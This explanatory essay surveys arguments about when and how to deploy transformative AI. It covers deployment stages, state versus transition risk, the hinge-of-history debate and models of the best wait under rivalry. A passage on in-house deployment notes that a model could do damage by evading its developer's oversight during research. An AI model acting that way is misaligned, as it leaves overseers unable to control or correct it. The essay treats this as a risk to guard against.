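# When and how to deploy transformative AI if the coming decades are pivotal

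## What has to be decided, and what do the terms mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and whoever succeeds will have to decide when and how to use it. If they deploy it early, before anyone understands it well, it might cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. If they wait, people will go on dying of diseases that the technology might have cured, dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics will persist, and a less careful developer may deploy first. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the next few decades may settle humanity's long-run future, which would make this decision one of the most important anyone will make.

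The decision is no longer remote. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and that they have made similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. As of December 2026, the world economy has changed nowhere near as much as it did in the industrial revolution, so most of the choices about how to use transformative systems are still open.

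### How large a change

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By his rough definition, AI counts as transformative if it sets off a transition at least as large as the one that farming or industry once brought about. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed one, under which any of the following would qualify:

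- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology, where that technology then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that becomes the main driver itself.

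Karnofsky admits that the detailed version is still far from precise, and that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Open Philanthropy later published a short clarification because people kept confusing transformative AI with a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much more modest change. It charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the shift that followed the original industrial revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

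A footnote to the same clarification suggests that by 1810 the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, although most had not yet happened. If AI follows the same pattern, people could make the decisive deployment years before its effects appear in growth statistics. Lock-in is the general term for an outcome, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes very hard to reverse.

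Superintelligence is the extreme case of transformative AI. Karnofsky, following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. AI could be transformative without meeting that definition. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could speed up technological progress enormously while remaining poor at much else. Many writers also use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not draw an exact line between AGI and superintelligence because he says his argument does not depend on it.

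### Deployment as a series of choices

Theoretical work on timing often treats deployment as a single launch by one actor. Bostrom does this too, because it makes the trade-offs easier to see, but he concedes in a note that the real process may be continuous and spread across many actors, with incremental advances, repeated deployments and gradual integration into the economy. Deployment ordinarily means putting a trained system to real use, inside or outside the organization that developed it, and it involves at least five decisions.

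Developers first decide whether to train the system at all. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and further rounds of training then refine the result. The developer has not deployed anything yet, but it now holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights effectively has the model. For this reason, *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

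In-house deployment means that the developer uses the system itself, mainly for AI research, before or without releasing it to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of this practice, assumes that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Bengio and colleagues count in-house systems among those the public and policymakers know least about.

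Much safety policy has nonetheless concentrated on tests before public release. METR criticises this focus in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), observing that such tests suit products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. An AI model can do damage before release if someone steals it or if it evades its developer's oversight while doing research.

Lawmakers have not agreed on whether in-house use counts as deployment. In California's law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. In-house use falls under separate duties: large developers must assess the catastrophic risks it creates and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, as legislators first passed it, counted a developer's own use as deployment. They have since amended it to follow California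 in distinguishing deployment from extensive internal use, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under California's definition, a company can truthfully say that it has not deployed a model that already writes most of its code. A broader definition that includes in-house use is better for questions of timing, because a system that speeds up AI research brings later advances sooner whether or not the public can buy it.

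The developer can then give selected partners access, as some developers did with their strongest models in 2026, or move to general release, where any paying or registered user can use the system. Staged release means widening access in steps, with a check before each step. In each case, the weights usually stay on computers the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards and, if necessary, switch the service off.

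Publishing the weights gives up that control. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, and no one can recall the downloaded copies or force later corrections on them. Some developers choose this deliberately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which presents open weights as a route to national sovereignty in AI.

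A developer can stop at any of these points, or skip some. It might keep a system in-house for a year and then release it to everyone at once.

### When and how

Transformative AI could be deployed now, after a fixed delay, after some condition is met, or never. A fixed delay is easy to state and check, but it may end before researchers have solved the safety problems, or long after. The date can also be pushed back repeatedly. Bostrom compares the decision-maker to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today." If the decision-maker is just as reluctant at each new date, a short delay can become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

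A condition, such as passing a set of safety tests, makes the date depend on evidence. Bostrom thinks such conditions might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that regulators could specify the criteria precisely enough. Few people who say "never" seem to mean it literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to doom, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But Bostrom reads even them as in favour of building it eventually, after a very long delay.

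"How" covers who gets the system, for which uses, with what safeguards, and how easily the developer could take it back. Giving a model to a dozen hospitals for drug research under close monitoring carries different risks from posting the same model online for anyone to download, even if both happen on the same day. So nobody can settle "when" before "how". A cautious, reversible start may be reasonable well before a general release is, and publishing the weights needs more confidence than either.

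People who want more time do not all want the same kind of delay. Some want a pause, which stops development for a while. Others want pacing, which deliberately slows capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. A front-runner can also act alone by burning the lead, which means using its time advantage over rivals for extra safety work. That delay ends, at the latest, when the front-runner can no longer risk letting rivals catch up. One worry about pauses in particular is overhang. Hardware or algorithms may accumulate during a pause, so that progress jumps when it ends and the world has less chance to adapt than it would have had with steady advances.

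### State risk, transition risk and the heart patient

State risk favors deploying AI sooner, while transition risk favors waiting. State risk builds up as long as the world stays in its present condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid: if nobody can deflect it, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029, because there is another year in which it could hit. Transition risk, which the EA Forum and Bostrom's book call step risk, is the one-off chance that the change to a new condition ends in catastrophe. For AI, this is the chance that deploying a system ends in catastrophe.

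The usual measure of state risk is a hazard rate, the chance per year of a bad event given that it has not yet happened. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction is about 1% over a decade and about 9.5% over a century. Transition risk does not build up over time in this way. Waiting lowers it only if people use the time to make deployment safer, and the yearly rate at which this work lowers it is called safety progress. If deployment today carried a 20% risk and safety progress were 10% a year, the risk would fall to 18% after one year, 16.2% after two and about 7% after ten.

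An EA Forum post argues that most of the danger probably lies in transitions, because man-made hazards account for most of the total risk and tend to be transition risks, while natural hazards tend to be state risks. I would not put much weight on that inference without more evidence.

 Nuclear arsenals are man-made, and the danger from them builds up year by year just as the danger from asteroids does.

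Bostrom's 2026 paper compares the trade-off to a decision about heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of death. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death during the operation, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on how he feels about risk, how much he values distant years against near ones, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. The operation represents deployment, death during surgery represents transition risk, the disease represents everything that kills people in the meantime, and the prospect of a better surgeon represents safety progress.

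Bostrom offers this comparison as a replacement for Russian roulette, which Hunt and Yampolskiy, among others, have compared to building superintelligence. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. Bostrom argues that humanity has no such safe option, since about 170,000 people already die every day and other threats to civilisation remain. Because waiting doesn't make a revolver safer, the roulette comparison also leaves out the question of timing.

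However, the surgery analogy has its own assumption, that the patient already has a fatal condition. Every individual has one, ageing, but humanity as a whole has nothing comparable. If humanity's state risk is low, a large gamble with its survival looks more like roulette than surgery. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's earlier book, records that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the transition risk. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the 2026 paper states the surgery comparison without qualification, when it holds only for readers who accept the paper's assumptions. That seems a fair criticism of the wording, although Bostrom does say early on that he is considering only the interests of existing people. The comparison is much less apt without that restriction.

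### Whose interests count

This restriction is a moral position called the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway. The impersonal view also counts the lives of the potentially vast number of people who will exist only if humanity survives. Suppose, leaving other dangers aside, that deployment this year would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, that a century of further work would cut the chance to 1%, and that a system that works as intended would let people live in good health for centuries. The impersonal view favours waiting, because that raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 99%, and a century is short compared with the future at stake. The person-affecting view favours deploying this year, because almost everyone now alive would die before the later date, whereas deploying now gives them a 90% chance of a far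 longer life. *Superintelligence 27* makes the general point that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because people alive today may die before the technology that could save them arrives.

Whether the two views disagree depends on how long the wait is and how much it reduces the risk. If one year of work cut the risk from 10% to 1%, both views would favour waiting, because at 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than 1% of the people now alive would die in that year.

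## Are the coming decades pivotal, and what follows for deployment if they are?

People who call the coming decades pivotal may mean that this is the most influential time in history, the most dangerous time, or the time when transformative AI arrives. These claims have different consequences for deployment, and one can be true without another. A century could be very dangerous while nobody alive could do anything about it, and transformative AI could arrive without endangering anyone's survival.

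### Influence, danger and arrival

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that humanity was gaining the power to transform itself and its surroundings, and that if it acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit made the claim in passing, with little argument. William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) tries to make the claim precise. It measures how influential a time is by the expected good someone could do then by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them. This measure depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential, even though the moment was pivotal.

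The philosopher Toby Ord made the claim about danger in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, counting as a catastrophe anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reviews his figures for particular dangers. Unaligned AI accounts for most of the total, at 1 in 10. Ord gives 1 in 30 to man-made risks that nobody has foreseen, and only 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. He warns that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The post considers even that too confident, and finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes systems that faithfully serve a malicious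 owner. In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book, Ord judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen.

In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky argues that AI that can automate scientific and technological research will probably be developed this century. For most of history, he says, more resources meant more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. That loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when richer societies stopped turning extra wealth into extra people. AI that produces ideas could restore the loop and speed up progress enough to make a galaxy-wide civilisation possible much sooner than most people expect. Karnofsky thinks the result could be anything from a utopia to a dystopia.

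### The case against the hinge

MacAskill thinks the claim about influence is very probably false. He first asks how likely it is, before looking at any evidence, that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. He estimates that a trillion trillion people are still to come if humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way. Someone who treats themselves as a random draw from all of these people should put the chance at one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is still just one in a hundred million.

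Overcoming a low starting probability, or prior, takes very strong evidence. A Bayes factor is the number by which evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis, and getting from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about ten million. MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a factor of about three, and he sees little reason to give informal arguments about future technology much more weight than that. When people conclude that they live at the decisive moment, he thinks bad reasoning is the more likely explanation, partly because the events of their own time are so vivid to them. Li Si, a philosopher in the state of Qin, made such a claim more than two thousand years ago when he urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

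MacAskill also argues that later generations have been better placed to do good because they knew more, and he expects that to continue. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that there were werewolves in Belgium and that slavery was natural, and had no idea how to protect the long-run future. Even in 1970 there was little anyone could do about misaligned AI. MacAskill therefore thinks altruists should generally save. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and whoever spends it then should also understand the world better.

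MacAskill grants that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times today's total annual output. Growth at anything like the present rate must therefore end fairly soon by historical standards, and a civilisation is most likely to discover the technologies that decide its future while it is growing fast. Karnofsky makes the same point about growth and adds that even if expansion through the galaxy began 100,000 years from now, we would still be living in the sliver of time before it. MacAskill answers that these points support a decisive period somewhere in the next few thousand years, which is a much weaker claim than that it is happening now. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he put the chance that it is happening now at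 between 0.1% and 1%, though he described the figure as made up and unstable.

### Is the prior really so low?

Ord replied in the comments under that post that the result depends almost entirely on the prior. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so he thinks the chance that a given century is the decisive one should fall as we look further ahead. He suggests treating the chance per period as unknown and revising it downwards the longer humanity goes without such an event. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000 for this one, depending on the version of the method. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the estimate to 5% or 2.5%, and modest evidence could take it above 10%.

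MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on the starting point, which could be the industrial revolution or the first mammals. The method would also make the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever. Ord agreed that it does not suit superlatives in general, and said he would use it mainly where an early event rules out later ones. That restriction seems reasonable, and it fits deployment well because the worry there is extinction and lock-in.

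Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different fault. MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that humanity will survive and become vast, whereas Parfit thought the present mattered because survival was in doubt. Allowing for extinction raises the prior. Suppose it is equally likely that ten more people will live or that a million more will. The average number of people is about 500,000, but your chance of being the most influential of them is about 5%, because half the time there are only ten. By the same reasoning, Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance of this generation being the last makes the prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. The minimum is about 1 in 77,000, so his correction does not make the claim probable by itself.

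Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that the surprising thing is how early we are. If the future is vast, it is already extremely unlikely that we would be among the first 100 billion or so people. Given that we are, it is not much harder to believe that early people matter a great deal, since a small population on one planet is far easier to destroy than one spread across the galaxy. Shlegeris adds that MacAskill's prior also undermines the case for saving. If investments compound for centuries, early investors have extraordinary power over the future, and the prior makes it just as unlikely that we are in that position.

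MacAskill's prior therefore cannot justify near-certainty that the claim is false. His other point, that the arguments for a hinge do not favor this decade over the next century, holds up better. That may settle the matter for a donor, who can save the money and give it later. A company with a working system can also wait, but it can leave the choice to wiser successors only if its rivals hold back too.

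### High risk means a short future

The claim about danger also has a problem, because a constant risk of extinction can make humanity's expected future short. Suppose the risk is 1% every year. The chance of surviving one year is 0.99, the chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of complete years humanity would survive, which is 0.99/0.01, or 99, though it could last longer with luck. Ord's estimate of one in six per century, if it never changed, would give an expected future of about five centuries.

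In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) uses this kind of model to argue against the common view that high existential risk makes reducing it astronomically valuable. Suppose each century of human life is worth v and carries an extinction risk of r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Cutting the risk in this century alone by a fraction f adds exactly fv, regardless of r.

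Suppose the risk is 20% a century and we halve it for this century. That adds ten percentage points to our chance of getting through, and getting through is worth five centuries on average, so we gain half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but getting through is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. The gains are equal because a higher risk leaves us more to remove but also shortens the future we can expect. Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. This raises the gain, but at 20% a century it stays modest unless value grows very fast.

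The way out of this problem is the "time of perils" hypothesis, named with a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad shows that the value of reducing risk depends heavily on the details of the hypothesis. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the perils is 20% a century.

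| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

He illustrates the difference between the short and long versions with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

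Thorstad then asks why risk should fall so far, and he finds the usual reasons weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how wisdom would cut risk by orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the largest risks come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 this century, and a colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

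In a footnote, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is a large omission for anyone thinking about deployment, because transformative AI is the one technology on the list that might plausibly reduce the danger within decades. It might also make the danger permanent if it left many rival powers with cheaper and better weapons. So a successful launch does not guarantee a long future, and how people deploy AI may determine whether the time of perils ends.

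### What the claims imply for deployment

State risk is a reason for haste only if successful deployment would reduce it. Suppose that deploying today carries a 10% transition risk and that success would end every other threat to survival. If those other threats amount to 1% a year, a ten-year delay exposes humanity to nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe. The delay would then improve the chance of long-run survival only if it cut the transition risk from 10% to below 0.5%.

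Ord's figures lead to a very different answer. Excluding AI, his total risk for the century is about 7%, or less than 0.1% a year, so a ten-year delay adds less than one percentage point of risk. Cutting the transition risk from 10% to 9.2% would more than offset that. A person can therefore believe that this is the most dangerous century in history and still want to wait, because most of the danger comes from deployment. And if deployment would not change the other risks, they are no reason to hurry.

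The claim about influence matters because some of the choices are irreversible. In MacAskill's example about information, you have a 60% chance of making the right decision and someone later would have an 80% chance, so you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 of a prize worth 1 to pass the decision on. If the prize is humanity's whole future, that is an enormous amount. Irreversibility makes it more valuable to keep options open, which usually favours waiting or starting with steps the developer can reverse. But waiting can also close options, because a nuclear war or a reckless rival's launch could come first and might leave no later decision to improve.

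Karnofsky's claim has the least to do with timing. The arrival of AI that automates research would make the deployment decision important but wouldn't show what to decide. Karnofsky issues a "Call to Vigilance" rather than a call to action, advising people to take whatever steps look good across many scenarios and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act well later.

If none of the three claims is true, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning applies, and governments would weigh cures and economic growth against accidents, misuse and lost jobs. Thorstad's model has much the same implication if risk stays high permanently, because safety work then competes with work on poverty and disease on roughly equal terms. Neither case justifies haste, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who now die in a year from all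 causes.

So calling the period pivotal favours neither speed nor delay. If the long-run future were twice as valuable as we thought, a failed deployment would destroy twice as much value, but so would a catastrophe while we waited. The date that gives the best chance of survival would be the same. Near-term gains such as faster growth would matter less by comparison.

### Planning without knowing the date

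*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) argues that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive and that plans should reflect this uncertainty. Ord means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he still thought transformative AI was likely to be a decade away. Someone who expects it sooner could accept most of his argument, because forecasters with early median dates also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, and his 80% interval extends beyond 2050.

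Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date for transformative AI suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is no better, because it will probably last until transformative AI arrives, when only blunt responses will be left. He wants governments to prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then.

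Preparing only for an early arrival would also be a mistake. Ord expects that if transformative AI came in 2028, much the same companies and governments would be in charge as today. By 2035 the leading developers might have gone bankrupt, China might be ahead in chips, and public opinion might support rules that are unthinkable now. Slow projects, such as founding a research field or training specialists, could also have produced results by then. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no chance of AI arriving first.

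For deployment, this favours rules that would work on either schedule. A law that names today's leading companies could be out of date by the time it mattered. A rule that takes effect when a system reaches a given level of capability would apply whether that happened in 2028 or 2045, as long as people could tell that it had happened. It may be hard to tell when Ord's milestones have been reached. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Broad Timelines* predicted that people will argue for years about whether AI has become able to take over from humanity, much as they have argued about whether AGI already exists. Regulators would need to agree on a measurable threshold before any system came close to it.

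## How long should deployment wait if the aim is humanity's long-run survival?

On the impersonal view, delay seems at first to be an enormous loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many future lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the universe. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If advanced computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

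Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add a hundredth of the total in expectation, as much as starting ten million years sooner. Bostrom therefore writes that reducing the risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

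The comparison holds for anyone who adds up value across people and cares about distant years roughly as much as near ones. Bostrom thinks it still holds if the future is discounted somewhat, but the discount can't be large. At a rate of 1% a year, each year of delay reduces the future's value by about 1%, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify only about a year of waiting.

State risk builds up during a delay, so it doesn't follow that anyone should wait ten million years. The best date maximizes humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

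### When to stop waiting

Binder published a short model of this choice on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021. In the model, a single decision-maker can build a superintelligence at any time and wants only to maximise the chance that humanity achieves its potential. Humanity succeeds if the system is aligned and goes extinct if it isn't.

Let b be the background hazard rate, which covers extinction from everything else. If b is constant, the chance of surviving a wait of t years is e^(−bt). Let r be the transition risk, which starts at r₀ and falls at a rate s as safety work proceeds, so that r = r₀e^(−st). The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch:

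e^(−bt) × (1 − r)

Waiting slightly longer reduces the first factor at a proportional rate of b. It raises the second, the chance of a successful launch, at a proportional rate of sr/(1 − r). Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and the time to launch comes when the two are equal. Bostrom sums up Binder's rule in the same way, as a balance between the proportional rate of safety improvement and the background hazard. Setting sr/(1 − r) equal to b and solving for r gives the highest risk at which the decision-maker should launch:

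r = b/(b + s)

With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk would take about 39 years to fall that far. If the background hazard is 1% a year instead, the acceptable risk is about 9% and the wait is about 17 years.

Some estimates of the background hazard are much lower. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers. It uses annual extinction risks of 0.00385% from domain experts and 0.00016% from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The table applies Binder's rule to all four figures, again with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year.

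| Background hazard per year | Acceptable launch risk | Best wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.00385% | 0.04% | 72 years | 99.7% |
| 0.00016% | 0.002% | 103 years | 99.98% |

The background hazard in the last row is about 600 times lower than in the second, but the wait is less than three times as long. Transition risk falls exponentially, so each further ten-fold reduction in it takes the same 23 years.

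The rate of safety progress affects the wait much more. With a background hazard of 0.1%, progress of 50% a year shortens the wait to 11 years, while progress of 1% a year lengthens it to 170 years and raises the acceptable risk to 9%. Without any progress, the decision-maker should launch at once, however dangerous the system is, because waiting only adds other risks.

Launching too early also reduces the chance of success more than launching too late. In the 0.1% case, the best wait is 39 years, which gives a 95.2% chance of success. Launching after 20 years would reduce that to 91.4%, and launching after 60 years to 94.1%. Someone unsure of the right date should therefore err on the late side, as long as the background hazard is that low.

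In Binder's model, giving up superintelligence for good is never the best choice. If the hazard from other dangers stays above some minimum for ever, extinction is eventually certain without superintelligence, so even a launch with a 99% risk of extinction is better. But those dangers might fade without superintelligence. If they added up to only a 7% risk of extinction over the whole future, and humanity could flourish without the technology, a launch with a risk above 7% would never be worthwhile.

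### Actors with more to fear

A government that fears a nuclear attack may put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year even if the risk of human extinction is only 0.1%. If it cares mainly about its own survival, it will accept a 9% risk from launching transformative AI, when humanity should accept only 1%. Binder warns that publishing safety techniques can therefore be dangerous. A technique that cuts the risk from 50% to 5% may lead the government to launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait.

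The warning depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the government were the only actor, it would have waited 17 years and then launched at a 9% risk, so giving it the technique would reduce the risk. Now suppose a careful developer invents the technique and keeps it private. The developer lowers the risk from 5% to 1% in about 16 years and launches just before the government would have. Including the background hazard during the wait, the total chance of failure is about 2.6%. Publishing the technique would raise that to 5%, because the government is less patient than the developer and would launch at once.

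People often respond to safer equipment by using it more boldly, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, describes how this could happen with AI even when only one lab is involved. Others do an amount S of safety work, and the lab then chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys. In the simplest case, its expected benefit is (k + C) × e^(−C/S), where k is the value of life without AI compared with catastrophe and e^(−C/S) is the chance of survival. The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is smaller than k.

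Suppose k is 1. With one unit of safety work, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. With two units, it deploys a system that leaves a 61% chance of survival, and with four units the chance falls to 47%. Survival becomes less likely because the lab adds enough capability to outweigh the extra safety. The post points out that aeroplanes went through a similar phase. If each flight were still as likely to crash as in the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

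Later safety work did make flying much less dangerous, because passengers gain little from a plane flown recklessly. Similarly, a lab would stop offsetting safety work once extra capability brought it little benefit. The post leaves open how strong this offsetting is in AI. It would be most likely at a developer that still has a great deal to gain from more capable systems.

### Other dangers that superintelligence might prevent

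Binder's single hazard rate combines dangers that behave differently. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) separates them, using Ord's estimates for the dangers other than AI. McAleese put the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%. He reasoned that the risk might be 90% or more without safety work, and that Ord's 10% for the century assumes a great deal of future work. He guessed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. A growing number of researchers and better models to study would speed this up, but progress would also slow as researchers solved the easiest problems first.

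McAleese estimates that natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add only about 0.003% of risk a year. A one-year delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. If there were no other dangers, he says, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

The risks from other new technologies make the comparison closer. McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8% this century, nearly as high as Ord's figure for AI. A superintelligence might protect humanity from these technologies. If it did, people would face only the risk from AI if it came first, but all of these risks in turn if it came last. McAleese concludes that delaying AI tends to lower total risk when the other risks are shrinking or are small compared with AI risk, and may raise it when they are growing or larger.

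But 8% spread evenly over the century is only about 0.08% a year, so by McAleese's own estimates a year of delay would still remove about 12 times as much risk as it added. Binder's rule gives a similar answer. If the chance of success starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point a year, waiting the full 50 years is best whenever the background hazard is below 1% a year.

But the danger from new technologies may not be spread evenly over time, and then delaying a little can lower humanity's chance of survival even when delaying much longer would raise it. Suppose a new biotechnology will arrive in five years and has an 8% chance of ending civilisation unless a superintelligence is there to manage it. On McAleese's figures for AI, and ignoring other dangers, launching in year 4 gives humanity a 54% chance of survival. Launching in year 6 gives 52%, because two more years of safety work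 don't make up for facing the biotechnology unaided. Launching in year 20 gives 64%, and waiting the full 50 years gives 92%.

Slowing the biotechnology as well would avoid this problem. McAleese favours differential technological development, Bostrom's term for holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This would allow more time for AI safety without exposing people to other new threats, although he admits that the necessary coordination may be hard.

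Delay can also make AI itself more dangerous. If hardware keeps getting cheaper during the wait, more organisations will be able to build a superintelligence, including small teams that can't afford safety staff and that regulators may not notice. A war between great powers could also increase the danger by ending cooperation and encouraging haste. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress too, so that the first developers remain few and visible.

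### Rivals and dangerous weaker systems

In Binder's model, nobody else can launch. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk depends on technical problems and also on market structure, resource constraints and institutions, because these last three affect how competing developers trade speed against safety.

Adding a rival to the model can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival will launch a system with a 50% risk of catastrophe. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable risk for a careful developer rises to 9%, from 1% without a rival. If the yearly chance of a rival launch is 10%, the acceptable risk rises to 25%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% falls to about 7 years, from 39 without a rival. These figures assume that the rival's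 system never gets safer and that neither side can persuade the other to stop. But uncertainty about rivals can easily affect the wait more than uncertainty about asteroids or nuclear war.

The background hazard may also rise as AI improves. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. Waiting once such systems exist would be more dangerous than waiting now.

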